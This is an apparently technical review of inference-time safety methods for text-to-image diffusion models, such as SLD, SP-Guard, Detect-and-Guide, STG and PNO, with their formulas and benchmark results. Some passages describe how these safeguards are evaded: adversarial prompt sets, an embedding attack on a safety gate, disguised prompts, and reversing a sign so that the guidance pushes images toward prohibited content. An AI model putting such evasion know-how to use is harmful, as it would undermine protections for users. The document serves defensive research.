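PromptSan's suffix is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that training adjusts freely. The vectors need not match any real words, so they can have effects that no phrase would produce. PromptGuard, an earlier method, learns its soft prompts from images. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptGuard's developers generated 760 unsafe images and edited each into a safe version. They then used textual inversion, a technique that adjusts a new vector until a model given that vector produces the desired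 images. PromptGuard adds the resulting vectors to every prompt at the same strength, including harmless ones.

Jing and colleagues designed PromptSafe to avoid both the image editing and the fixed strength. GPT-4o rewrote unsafe prompts into safe ones, and the researchers kept 572 pairs that were close in meaning and whose safe version produced an image that a checker accepted. For each unsafe prompt, the training program compares three noise predictions: n_u for the unsafe prompt, n_s for its safe rewrite, and n for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt in front. It adjusts the soft prompt to lower this loss:

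max(0, ‖n − n_s‖² − ‖n − n_u‖² + M)

The loss reaches zero once n is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by at least the margin M. A second loss keeps the soft prompt from changing the predictions for the safe rewrites.

The balance between these two losses determines how much the protection reduces image quality. In a test on sexual prompts, a weight of 0.1 on the safety loss and 0.9 on the other gave a violation rate of 66.5 per cent and a CLIP score of 26.3. With the safety weight at 0.7, the violation rate was 6.0 per cent and the CLIP score 24.2. At 0.8, the violation rate fell to 1.0 per cent, but the CLIP score dropped to 20.3, a large loss of fidelity.

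PromptSafe reduces this drawback with a gate, a small classifier that gives each prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the soft prompt by it. The average score was 0.99 for malicious prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones, so a typical harmless prompt gets the soft prompt at 7 per cent of its full strength. In one test, switching off the gate lowered the CLIP score from 26.3 to 22.6.

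Across sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, Jing and colleagues measured an average violation rate of 38.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 6.2 per cent for PromptGuard and 2.4 per cent for PromptSafe. PromptSafe's CLIP score on harmless captions was 26.3, compared with 26.6 for the unprotected model and 25.8 for PromptGuard. Jing and colleagues developed PromptSafe, so the PromptGuard figures come from a competitor. The checker that judged the test images and the one that selected the safe training prompts also come from the same earlier study, which probably helps PromptSafe. Still, PromptSafe also worked on types of harm missing from its training, lowering the violation rate from 14.5 per cent to 2.0 per cent on prompts from five other I2P categories, including self-harm and hate.

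The gate is the weak point. Jing and colleagues made small changes to prompt embeddings to make the gate misclassify them, and its accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99 per cent to 70 per cent. The violation rate rose from 6.3 per cent to 11.0 per cent, and image quality got worse because the gate treated more of the harmless prompts as toxic. Someone typing into a website cannot alter an embedding this precisely, but might find words with a similar effect.

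All these methods except SAFREE decide how to change the embedding before the first denoising step, and SAFREE decides from the prompt alone. SafeRedir, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, also examines the forming image. At each step, a small network reads the latent, the prompt embedding and the step number, and judges whether the picture is becoming unsafe. If it is, the network predicts a direction for each token, a strength between 0 and 1, and a mask that concentrates the change on the tokens most responsible. The new embedding of a token p is:

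p + strength × direction × ‖p‖

The mask is used to calculate the direction, which has a length of about one, so a strength of 0.5 moves the token by half its own length. The network trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept, such as a naked and a clothed woman by a waterfall, and learns which shift turns one embedding into the other. Other methods calculate changes to the embedding from a classifier's gradient during sampling, which makes them a form of guidance.

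The latent helps most with prompts that disguise their meaning. On the MMA prompts, a detector that used only the text recognised the danger at 52 per cent of the denoising steps, compared with 75 per cent for the full detector. The practical gain is smaller because SafeRedir acts as soon as it recognises danger at a single step. The text-only detector recognised danger at least once for 93.5 per cent of the prompts, and the full detector for 99.6 per cent.

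In tests with explicit nudity prompts, SafeRedir removed the nudity from 99.8 per cent of the images. An object detector still found a person in 95.6 per cent of them, compared with 96.6 per cent without protection, so SafeRedir rarely removed the person along with the nudity. It added less than 1.5 per cent to the generation time. The violation rate was 0.7 per cent on I2P prompts and 1.7 per cent on MMA prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises a new attack against the protected model, succeeded on 9.4 per cent of the nudity prompts but on 50.2 per cent of the prompts for Van Gogh's style. A style affects the whole picture, so it may be harder to remove by changing a few tokens.

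The researchers also gave the attacker the further goal of evading SafeRedir's detector. Its success rate on nudity peaked at 7.8 per cent, below the ordinary attack's 9.4 per cent. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so this attack was probably not a strong one. The percentages fit a set of 64 prompts, in which case the two results differ by one prompt.

### Where prompt changes fail

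Many prompts that produce prohibited images contain nothing a text check would obviously catch. Zhao and colleagues mention "Dita Von Teese", a burlesque performer, and Liu and colleagues cite "a person near a bathtub". Wu and colleagues show a prompt for an actress in the style of "Bathing the Red Horse", a painting by Petrov-Vodkin, and had to blur the resulting image for publication. POSI's rewrite kept the actress and the painting and asked for "a serene moment". POSI could change this prompt because it rewrites without waiting for a detector. VALOR, PromptSan and PromptSafe do not intervene when their text checks detect no danger, and only a system that examines the image can catch a problem the prompt does not reveal.

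A rewriter can also remove harmless parts of a request. VALOR's instructions for unsafe prompts forbid words such as "zombie", "blood", "drug" and "suicide" in the rewrite. A user who wants a zombie for a Halloween invitation may get something else, and a charity could have trouble making a suicide prevention poster. The usual measures miss these losses if they compare the image with the rewritten prompt. If they compare it with the original, they penalize the rewriter even for removing what it was supposed to remove. People would have to judge whether the image keeps the permitted part of the request.

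Image models can also mishandle negation. Zhao and colleagues point out that "naked running is forbidden" can produce naked runners, because the model does not represent the prohibition. The word "naked" has a typical appearance that cross-attention can copy into the picture, while "forbidden" has hardly any. For the same reason, an operator who adds "no nudity" to every prompt could make nudity more likely.

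It is unclear how often models mishandle negation in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues wrote 452 prompts in which the wording and the intention may differ, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images for 9.5 per cent of them. The set also contains health warnings, history lessons and openly harmful requests, so this figure is not a failure rate for negation. VALOR lowered the rate to between 3 and 6 per cent with three of the four language models they tried. With the smallest language model, it missed about a third of the prompts it should have caught.

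Adding words to a prompt does not guarantee that the image model will follow them. VALOR's last resort is to ask for a "safe and respectful composition". In the I2P test, which may not have included this step, 7.3 per cent of the images were still unsafe. The problem is worse for hard engineering constraints such as "porosity of exactly 20 per cent", because the encoder only converts the phrase into a few tokens and no step of the sampler measures the porosity.

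None of these methods protects a model that people can download, because users can run the model without them. SafeRedir assumes an attacker who can only send prompts to a running service.

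## How do negative prompts and safety guidance steer an image away from a concept?

An image model that mishandles "no nudity" has usually still learned to depict nudity. An operator can therefore keep the word out of the prompt and pass it to the sampler separately. At each step, the sampler computes what the word would add to the image and subtracts it.

### Negative prompts

In classifier-free guidance, u is the noise prediction without the prompt and c the prediction with it. A negative prompt replaces u with n, the prediction for the unwanted text:

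guided prediction = n + s(c − n)

With a negative prompt, the combined prediction is sc − (s − 1)n, where s is the guidance scale, c is the prediction for the prompt and n is the prediction for the unwanted text. At a scale of 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the sampler adds c 7.5 times and subtracts n 6.5 times. The Bayesian argument behind ordinary guidance also applies here. Ordinary guidance favours images that fit the prompt better than they fit the training data as a whole, and a negative prompt replaces the training data in that comparison with the unwanted text.

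Suppose a latent entry has an unconditional prediction u = 0.10 and a prompt prediction c = 0.30, so plain guidance gives 1.60. If the negative prompt's prediction n is 0.32, the prompt and the unwanted text push the entry in the same direction by nearly the same amount, and the negative prompt reduces the result to 0.32 + 7.5 × (−0.02) = 0.17. If n is 0.05, the prompt already pushes the entry away from the unwanted content, but the negative prompt still raises the result to 0.05 + 7.5 × 0.25, or about 1.93. The negative prompt changes every entry where n differs from u, so it tends to alter the whole picture.

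A negative prompt adds almost no computation, because the sampler still runs the network only twice per step. But the scale s now controls both how strongly the image follows the user's prompt and how strongly it avoids the negative prompt, so an operator who raises s to push harder against nudity also exaggerates the user's prompt. At s = 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

The formula also works poorly when a user asks for exactly what the negative prompt names. In that case, c and n are nearly equal, so c − n is close to zero and the formula returns roughly n, the prediction for the unwanted content. The picture may be less exaggerated than with plain guidance, but the formula still steers it toward nudity.

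Negative prompts also work with newer models. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose network predicts a velocity (how the noisy image should change) instead of the noise. A model that can read images inspects the unfinished picture at each step, and the system adds what it recognises to the negative prompt. If the user wants "a new type of pet" and a cat begins to form, the system adds "cat". This raised the generation time from 22 to 35 seconds. The researchers wanted more original pictures and did not test safety, but an operator could presumably use the same loop to look for prohibited content.

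### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues wanted to remove unwanted content while changing the rest of the picture as little as possible. Their form of safety guidance, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), leaves u where it is and subtracts a safety term γ:

guided prediction = u + s(c − u − γ), with γ = μ(n − u)

The prediction n now comes from a fixed list of 20 terms, including "hate", "harassment", "brutality" and "cruelty". This requires an extra run of the network at each step, which increases computation by about half, but it lets users still write their own negative prompts. In the code documented in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the user's negative prompt replaces u, and the safety text has a separate input.

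The factor μ decides where the safety term applies and how strongly. SLD calculates it separately for each entry of the latent:

μ = min(1, |k(c − n)|) if c − n < λ, and μ = 0 otherwise

Here λ is a threshold and k is a safety scale, usually in the hundreds or thousands. Schramowski and colleagues print max(1, |k(c − n)|) in both the equation and the appendix pseudo-code, but their explanation only makes sense with min, because they write that they clip the factor to avoid artefacts and that a larger k only sets more values to 1. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) also gives the formula with min.

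The method has four settings, called Weak, Medium, Strong and Max. Medium uses k = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. For the entry with n = 0.32, the difference c − n is −0.02, which is below the threshold. The product |k(c − n)| is 20, so the cap reduces μ to 1. The safety term is then 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22, and the guided prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05. If the formula used max instead of min, μ would be 20 and the guided prediction would be −31.4, far outside the normal range for a noise prediction.

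For the entry with n = 0.05, c − n is 0.25, well above the threshold, so μ is 0 and the prediction stays at 1.60. SLD is selective because it leaves entries like this one unchanged. A negative prompt would have moved the same entry to 1.93.

The selection is crude because the threshold applies to the signed difference c − n. Reversing every sign in the first example gives u = −0.10, c = −0.30 and n = −0.32. The prompt leans toward the unwanted content as much as before, but c − n is now +0.02, so Medium does not select the entry. Strong, with a threshold of 0.025, would select it. A higher threshold selects more relevant entries, but also more irrelevant ones. Max sets the threshold to 1.0, which probably includes most of the latent.

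Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up period, SLD calculates the safety term without applying it, so that the composition can form undisturbed. It also keeps a running average ν of past safety terms, the momentum, and adds a share of it to the current one:

γ = μ(n − u) + mν, and then ν becomes bν + (1 − b)γ

The momentum accumulates during the warm-up, so SLD pushes harder against content that has been forming from the start. If the three predictions stayed the same from step to step, γ would approach μ(n − u)/(1 − m). With Medium's m of 0.3, this limit is 1.43 times the basic term, and the entry in the first example would end up at about −0.76 instead of −0.05. With the m of 0.5 used in Strong and Max, the limit is twice the basic term.

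Where μ is 1, and ignoring momentum, SLD's formula simplifies to u + s(c − n). A negative prompt gives n + s(c − n), so the two differ only in the starting point. With an explicit prompt, where c is close to n, SLD falls back to about u, an image of nothing in particular, whereas the negative prompt falls back to the unwanted content. (If c and n are exactly equal, μ is 0 and SLD does nothing, but with k at 1,000 a difference of 0.001 is enough for full strength.)

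### Results for negative prompts and SLD

Schramowski and colleagues tested both methods on I2P with ten images per prompt, using the 20-term list as the negative prompt. They measured FID on COCO captions, but not for the negative prompt.

| Method | Warm-up steps | Threshold | Flagged images, I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | – |
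| SLD Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| SLD Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| SLD Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD Max | 0 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The researchers write that negative prompts reduce inappropriate content less than Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does, but their results support this only for SLD's Strong and Max settings. The negative prompt did much better than the Weak setting and about as well as Medium.

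SLD's advantage over a negative prompt is that it changes the picture less for the same protection. Yu and Moon repeated the I2P comparison with four detectors and averaged their violation rates. The negative prompt and SLD's Medium setting were again close, at 14.7 and 15.3 per cent, but the LPIPS distance from the unprotected image was 0.45 for the negative prompt and 0.34 for Medium. The Strong setting changed the pictures as much as the negative prompt did but had a lower violation rate, 11.6 per cent.

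The settings also differ in what they remove. According to Schramowski and colleagues, Weak usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. Medium tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings add more clothing, such as a dress. The researchers recommend adding an output filter for services used by children.

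SLD works well on average but fails on some prompts. For a random group of 25 I2P prompts, the researchers estimated the share of flagged images for the worst prompt in the group. It was 96 per cent without protection, 72 per cent with the Strong setting and 60 per cent with the Max setting. False alarms inflate these figures, but a user who happens to enter one of the bad prompts may still get little protection.

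SLD's Strong setting also reduced nudity in the test with "japanese body" and its equivalents for other countries, from 35 to 9.25 per cent of images on average and from over 75 to 12 per cent for Japan. It weakened the association between nationality and nudity but did not remove it, since the countries with the most nudity before still tended to have the most afterwards (the rank correlation was 0.52).

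The effect of SLD on ordinary images is less clear. Schramowski and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare images made with and without SLD for DrawBench, a set of harmless test prompts. Depending on the setting, workers rated the SLD image as equal or better in quality in 62 to 64 per cent of judgements, and as equal or better at matching the prompt in 59 to 61 per cent. The researchers conclude that users slightly prefer SLD's images, but these percentages include ties. At the Max setting, about 36 per cent of the quality judgements favoured the image made without SLD. If more than about 27 per cent were ties, fewer judgements favoured the SLD image than the original.

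Yu and Moon measured a much larger increase in FID at Max. On COCO captions, it rose by more than 14 points, from 19.36 to 33.85, whereas Schramowski and colleagues had found a rise of about 4. Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 30,000 captions, so the difference probably comes from implementation details. Yu and Moon were promoting a competing method, but their CLIP scores also got worse at Max, falling from 0.310 to 0.288.

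### Why negative prompts act late

SLD's warm-up is based on the assumption that guidance can start after the composition has formed. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how late it can start. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and recorded each word's cross-attention weights as a map over the image.

In a picture of a woman, attention for the word "glasses" reached her face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network computes the ordinary prompt's prediction, c, and the negative prompt's prediction, n, separately from the same latent, and they are combined only by subtraction. Because the negative prompt mentions only glasses, the network cannot place them on her face when computing n until a face is visible in the latent.

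Ban and colleagues then measured how strongly the unwanted word attended to the picture compared with the most closely related word in the prompt, using 10 pairs of prompts and 10 random seeds. For nouns, this ratio peaked at about step 5. For adjectives such as "rusty", it levelled off around step 10, because the object has to form before the adjective can be matched to part of it.

From that point, both predictions contain the object in the same place, so subtracting the negative prompt's prediction cancels the object. If the predictions line up too late, the object remains. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt's prediction did not place the plant in the right corner until step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, so the subtraction changed only small details.

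Applying a negative prompt too early can add the concept it is meant to remove. Ban and colleagues took prompts that did not produce glasses and applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. The finished pictures contained glasses.

A negative prompt can push an image toward the object it is meant to exclude, which the researchers call the inducing effect. For example, subtracting glasses from a picture that contains none leaves a sort of negative of them. The network has learned what normal pictures look like, so its next prompted prediction compensates by moving back toward glasses. The researchers tested this by measuring how much of the prompted prediction pointed toward the unwanted object, with and without the negative prompt. The share was larger with the negative prompt, on average over 10 seeds for each of five pairs of prompts.

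The second is a momentum effect, separate from the momentum that SLD adds on purpose. Noise predictions change little from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5 per cent over the first 25 steps. If the operator drops the negative prompt, the compensation continues for a while with nothing to oppose it, and glasses appear.

An operator can avoid this by leaving the negative prompt on until the end or by starting it later. Starting later also protects the rest of the picture. In Ban and colleagues' tests, removing an object took about ten steps of negative prompting from the first step but only about four from the sixth. Starting after step 11 no longer worked. They settled on steps 5 to 15 and tried to remove everyday objects from images made with 1,000 captions from each of six collections. GPT-4V judged the object gone in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per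 cent when the negative prompt stayed on throughout. (The table's caption reverses these two figures, but the ratios printed beside them fit only this reading.) In about 83 per cent of comparisons, the image made with the shorter period of negative prompting was closer to the original.

A negative prompt is a weak prohibition. At the 63 per cent removal rate, more than a third of the objects remained, even though they were ordinary objects in pictures that nobody had designed to resist removal. Human judges put the removal rate at 80 per cent.

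The timings roughly fit SLD's results. Step 5 of 30 corresponds to about step 8 of 50, close to Strong's 7-step warm-up. Step 11 corresponds to about step 18, so Weak, which waits 15 steps, starts shortly before the point where Ban and colleagues' negative prompts stopped working. The comparison is loose because the models and samplers differ, and Weak also has the lowest threshold and no momentum.

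### SP-Guard: adjusting the strength to the prompt

A fixed setting also treats all prompts alike. Yu and Moon show one prompt that needed only Medium, another that needed Max, and some that still produced unsafe content at Max. They attribute these failures to the cap on μ, which prevents SLD from pushing harder against very unsafe prompts, and to the loose threshold, which spreads the guidance over unrelated areas.

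They also object that μ grows with the distance between c and n, although guidance should be strongest where the prompt and the unwanted text agree. At k = 1,000, μ reaches its cap almost at once, so the distance hardly affects it. But the objection does apply to where SLD acts. In an entry with c = 0.30 and n = 0.90, the prompt has little in common with the unwanted text. Because c − n is negative, SLD still applies the full safety term of 0.80, and the prediction drops from 1.60 to −4.40.

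SP-Guard first estimates how dangerous the prompt is. The difference c − u is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture, and n − u is the direction of an unwanted concept. During the first 10 of 50 steps, SP-Guard only watches. It calculates the cosine similarity between the two directions at each step, averages it over the steps, and repeats this for every concept on its list. The highest average becomes the prompt's risk score. From then on, SP-Guard uses SLD's formula with a different factor:

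μ = strength × risk × mask

The strength is 4 at first and drops to 1 in the later steps to avoid artefacts. SP-Guard treats a negative risk score as zero. The mask is zero except in the 10 per cent of entries where n − u is largest in absolute value. Yu and Moon take these to be the places where the concept would appear. In those entries, the mask is 1, plus the cosine similarity of the two directions at that position if that similarity is positive.

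If a prompt has a risk score of 0.5 and the similarity at some position is 0.8, then μ is 4 × 0.5 × 1.8 = 3.6, well above SLD's cap of 1. For a mostly harmless prompt with a risk score of 0.05 and the same similarity, μ would be 0.36.

Yu and Moon compared the methods on four sets of prompts. The violation rates are again averages over four detectors.

| Prompt set | No protection | Negative prompt | SLD Max | SP-Guard |
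|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 25.2% | 14.7% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 78.5% | 72.7% | 33.8% | 25.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.3% | 57.5% | 41.9% | 48.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 27.2% | 19.8% | 13.4% | 15.1% |

SLD Max was safer than SP-Guard on three of the four sets, but SP-Guard's main advantage is that it preserves more of the picture. Its FID on harmless captions was 20.78, compared with 19.36 for the unprotected model and 33.85 for SLD Max. On I2P, its images had an LPIPS distance of 0.39 from the originals, compared with 0.56 for SLD Max. An operator whose users mostly write harmless prompts would probably accept a slightly higher violation rate to keep images closer to the originals.

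The negative prompt barely helped on Ring-A-Bell, whose adversarial prompts are designed to reproduce the embedding of the prohibited concept. This means c is probably close to n, and when the two are close, a negative prompt falls back to the unwanted content. No method in the table did well on MMA-Diffusion, where SP-Guard's violation rate was still nearly 50%.

### Detect-and-Guide: finding the place in the picture

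SP-Guard infers the location of unwanted content from the size of the noise differences. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-attention maps instead. The network can compute an attention map for any text, even text that is not in the prompt, so a map for "nude person" should have high values wherever a nude person is forming in the image.

The map from the ordinary embedding of "nude person" spread into the background and highlighted a cat, perhaps because cats wear no clothes. The researchers therefore adjusted the embedding, without changing the image model's weights, until its maps matched outlines of naked skin that could be checked by hand. They needed only eight generated images. Five contained nudity, which a segmentation program outlined, leaving out hair and faces. The other three were safe pictures whose correct map was blank. The improved embedding also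 worked on pictures in other styles, and it produced hardly any strong values on a bare wall.

While the image forms, Detect-and-Guide computes this map at each step and scales its values from 0 to 1. It changes only places with a value of at least 0.01. The strength of the safety term there is:

5 × (share of the picture with a value of at least 0.5) × (a factor from 1 to 5 that rises with the local value)

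If a fifth of the picture clearly shows nudity, the first two parts multiply to 1, and the strength ranges from 1 at the edges to 5 where the map is most certain. If almost nothing on the map reaches 0.5, the guidance drops nearly to zero. A small nude figure in the background also gets weaker guidance than one that fills the frame. Li and colleagues observed that smaller figures form later and need less guidance.

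Detect-and-Guide was tested on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, with four images per prompt, using NudeNet to count exposed body parts. The count fell from 1,070 without protection to 86 with Detect-and-Guide, compared with 660 for SLD Medium and 207 for SLD Strong. Most of the remaining detections were female breasts (47, down from 838) and male chests (32, down from 91). Detect-and-Guide also changed harmless pictures less than SLD Strong did, with an FID of 23.7 compared with 41.1, both measured against the unprotected model's images for harmless captions.

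It did less well on adversarial prompts. The number of exposed body parts detected fell by 88 per cent on Ring-A-Bell and by 78 per cent on MMA-Diffusion, where 612 remained. SLD Strong reduced it by 43 and 48 per cent respectively. SLD Weak and Medium left 7 per cent more detections on Ring-A-Bell than the unprotected model. One picture with several people can add many detections, but the two weaker settings offered no protection against this attack.

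Li and colleagues traced some of the failures to prompts that appear to trigger an unsafe picture the model has memorised from its training data. The latent becomes fixed on that picture within the first few steps, sometimes fewer than five, and later guidance cannot move it to a safe one. Detect-and-Guide waits five steps before it starts, and SP-Guard, which spends ten steps measuring the risk, would presumably have the same problem. Starting earlier would disturb the composition of all other pictures.

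SP-Guard and Detect-and-Guide can both cover more than nudity, though there is less evidence for the other concepts. SP-Guard takes a list of concepts, and its I2P results include violence and the other categories. In a supplement, Li and colleagues extend Detect-and-Guide to blood and weapons using three labelled images per concept, and take the highest of the three map values at each location.

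Handling the concepts separately may matter, because pushing an image away from one kind of harm can work against pushing it away from another. *When Safety Collides* (2026) compares the safety directions for different categories of harm and finds that they conflict across many prompts and steps. SLD makes a single prediction for all 20 of its terms, so that prediction can only be a compromise between these directions.

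### What the model has to know

All of these methods subtract the model's prediction for the unwanted content, so they depend on what the model has learned about the term used to describe it. If the model has learned nothing about a term, the prediction n for that term is about the same as the unconditional prediction u. SLD's safety term μ(n − u) is then close to zero, and a negative prompt reduces to plain guidance. An operator who adds the name of a new extremist symbol to the list may therefore get no protection. The model may still be able to draw the symbol if its training images showed it under other captions.

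Schramowski and colleagues advise developers to balance the training data rather than remove all inappropriate images, since a model trained without them would probably be worse at recognising what to avoid. The argument is reasonable for blood or artistic nudity, but it cannot justify keeping material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse. The researchers also caution that what the model treats as "obscene gestures" or "humiliation" reflects the views of the people represented in its training data, and other groups may define these terms differently.

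Schramowski and colleagues warn that anyone could reverse the direction of the safety term and so build a model that produces mainly inappropriate images. This only requires changing a minus sign to a plus. The entry with n = 0.32 then becomes 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 + 0.22) = 3.25, about twice its value under plain guidance. Someone with a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion can already ask for such images directly, so the reversal gives them little new ability. However, it would push the images generated from other users' harmless prompts toward prohibited content without visibly changing the prompts.

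The researchers also worry about censorship, because an operator could add a political movement to the list of suppressed concepts as easily as nudity. They urge everyone who uses SLD to disclose what it suppresses. In the version described in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the program returns the active list with every image, and whoever runs the code can read and edit it. Website users see the list only if the operator chooses to show it.

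## What is gained by guiding with a classifier or with example images?

Negative prompts and SLD can push an image away only from content that the operator can name and that the model associates with that name. Some prohibited content is hard to name, such as a private person's face or, in an example from Kil and colleagues, a drug deal that the prompt calls "a dark exchange in an alley". If the operator has a classifier that recognises the content, or example images of it, either can be used to steer the sampler.

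### Classifier guidance

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a latent will become a safe image. By Bayes' rule, the density of safe latents is proportional to the ordinary density times this probability:

p(z_t | prompt, safe) ∝ p(z_t | prompt) × p(safe | z_t, prompt)

Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

∇log p(z_t | prompt, safe) = ∇log p(z_t | prompt) + ∇log p(safe | z_t, prompt)

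A noise prediction is roughly −σ times the gradient of a log density, so the sampler can keep the prompted prediction c and add one term:

guided prediction = c − σ∇log p(safe | z_t, prompt)

The new gradient points in the direction that raises the log probability fastest for a small change to the latent. If the classifier computes its probability p from a raw score a with the logistic function, the gradient is (1 − p)∇a. It is therefore 90 per cent of ∇a at p = 0.1 but only 1 per cent at p = 0.99, so the guidance fades once the image looks safe to the classifier.

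The classifier has to classify half-finished latents. This is difficult for a detector like NudeNet, which was trained on clean images, because an early latent is almost pure noise. Training the classifier on noisy images solves this, but one team that did so had to retrain CLIP from scratch, at great expense.

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, avoided this by showing the classifier a clean picture instead. At each step, their sampler computes the estimate of the finished latent, (z_t − σN)/α, decodes it into an image and passes the image to an ordinary classifier. With a loss ℓ that is high for unwanted images, the formula becomes:

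guided prediction = N + s∇ℓ(estimate)

The program computes the gradient by backpropagating the loss through the classifier, the decoder and the denoising network to z_t. Any differentiable classifier will work. Bansal and colleagues used a face recogniser, an object detector, a segmentation network and CLIP, but did not test safety.

Their guided images often had strange artefacts. Lowering the guidance strength did not reliably remove them, because for some constraints no strength gave an image that was both realistic and compliant. Instead, they repeated each sampling step. The sampler takes the step, adds fresh noise to return to the previous noise level, and takes the step again. With CLIP as the guide, they did this eight times per step, so generation takes roughly eight times as much computation.

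The early estimate is also an unreliable predictor of the finished image, because a noisy latent could still become many different images and the estimate is their average. If half of them are nudes and half are clothed figures, the probability of nudity is 50 per cent, but a detector may find no nudity in the blurred average. The estimate becomes more accurate as the noise falls, but by then the composition is largely fixed.

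### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the same estimate but apply the gradient to the prompt embedding. If g is a safety score for images, their method, STG, changes the embedding e during sampling:

e ← e + ρ∇g(estimate)

The gradient is taken with respect to e, and ρ sets the strength of the update. The denoising network then makes its prediction from the new embedding. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, g is minus the CLIP similarity between the image and a text about violence. STG skips the update when g is already high enough.

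A gradient applied to the latent can push it into regions that contain no realistic images. STG slightly changes the prompt embedding instead, so every noise prediction still comes from the model. Na and colleagues show that, for small ρ, this amounts to classifier guidance with a different definition of safety, under which a latent counts as safer when the embedding change that raises g also makes the latent more probable.

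Guiding through the embedding helps because a detector's confidence is not a true probability. In a toy example from Na and colleagues, the prompt produced points around (1, 0), the safe region was centred on (1, 2), and correct guidance would have produced points around (1, 1). They replaced the exact safety function with one that ranked all points in the same order but decreased at the wrong rate. Guidance applied directly to the points then ended up further from the correct result than guidance through the embedding.

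Protection and cost were also measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4, apparently with the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. STG's settings differ in strength and in how often it updates the embedding.

| Method | Violation rate | LPIPS from original | Seconds per four images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92% | – | 15.8 | 8 GB |
| SLD | 24% | 0.35 | 22.7 | 14 GB |
| SAFREE | 64% | 0.27 | 23.2 | 14 GB |
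| STG, few updates | 21% | 0.10 | 23.9 | 45 GB |
| STG, more updates | 12% | 0.16 | 30.4 | 45 GB |
| STG, most updates | 8% | 0.16 | 50.8 | 45 GB |

STG protected as well as SLD or better while changing the pictures much less. Its main drawback is memory use, because computing the gradient requires storing intermediate results from the network, the decoder and the detector. Using 16-bit numbers halved the memory and cut the time by about a third without weakening the protection. On harmless COCO captions, STG had a slightly better FID than the unprotected model (22.0 against 23.2) and a slightly worse CLIP score (31.1 against 32.0).

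The nudity results overstate STG's effectiveness because NudeNet both guided the images and evaluated them. The violence results are better evidence because CLIP guided the images and GPT-4o evaluated them. On Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts, STG's strongest setting reduced the violation rate from 96 to 23 per cent on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, from 88 to 32 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 89 to 30 per cent on FLUX, another recent model.

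*VESFlow* argues that safety methods which steer over many denoising steps are poorly suited to newer models that need only a few. STG did reduce violations on one such model, LCM, from 98 to 20 per cent, but it also changed the images a great deal. Their LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.52, the largest in the test.

### Prompt-noise optimization

Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, do without the early estimate. Their method, PNO, generates the whole image, has Q16 score it, and traces the score back through every denoising step. It then adjusts the prompt embedding and the noise, and generates the image again. The noise includes both the starting latent and the fresh noise that some samplers add at each step. PNO lowers this loss, where q is Q16's probability that the image is safe:

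loss = 5 − 5q + λ × (penalty for noise that no longer looks Gaussian)

It stops when the image scores well enough or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Adjusting both the embedding and the noise works better than adjusting either alone, since the embedding mostly determines what the picture shows and the noise determines how it is shown. Peng and colleagues tested this on 331 of the worst I2P prompts. When they adjusted only the noise, Q16 still flagged 20 per cent of the images after an average of 28 rounds. When they adjusted only the embedding, it flagged 3 per cent, but the CLIP score fell to 20.8. Adjusting both reduced the flagged share to 1 per cent in an average of 6.6 rounds, with a CLIP score of 23.9.

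They gave every rival method ten attempts per prompt and kept the safest image. They counted an image as inappropriate if at least two of four vision-language models flagged it.

| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Flagged by other models | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43% | 31% | 27.3 |
| Negative prompt | 17% | 9% | 25.6 |
| SLD | 9% | 7% | 23.5 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 18.3 |
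| PNO, small adjustments | 12% | 8% | 25.8 |
| PNO, large adjustments | 1% | 5% | 23.9 |

Q16 flagged a ninth as many violations for PNO with large adjustments as for SLD. The other models showed a much smaller difference, 5 per cent for PNO against 7 per cent for SLD, or about seven prompts. On 50 violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, Q16 flagged none of PNO's images and the other models flagged 8 per cent. For SLD, Q16 flagged 12 per cent and the other models 32 per cent, so PNO clearly removed a lot of real violence.

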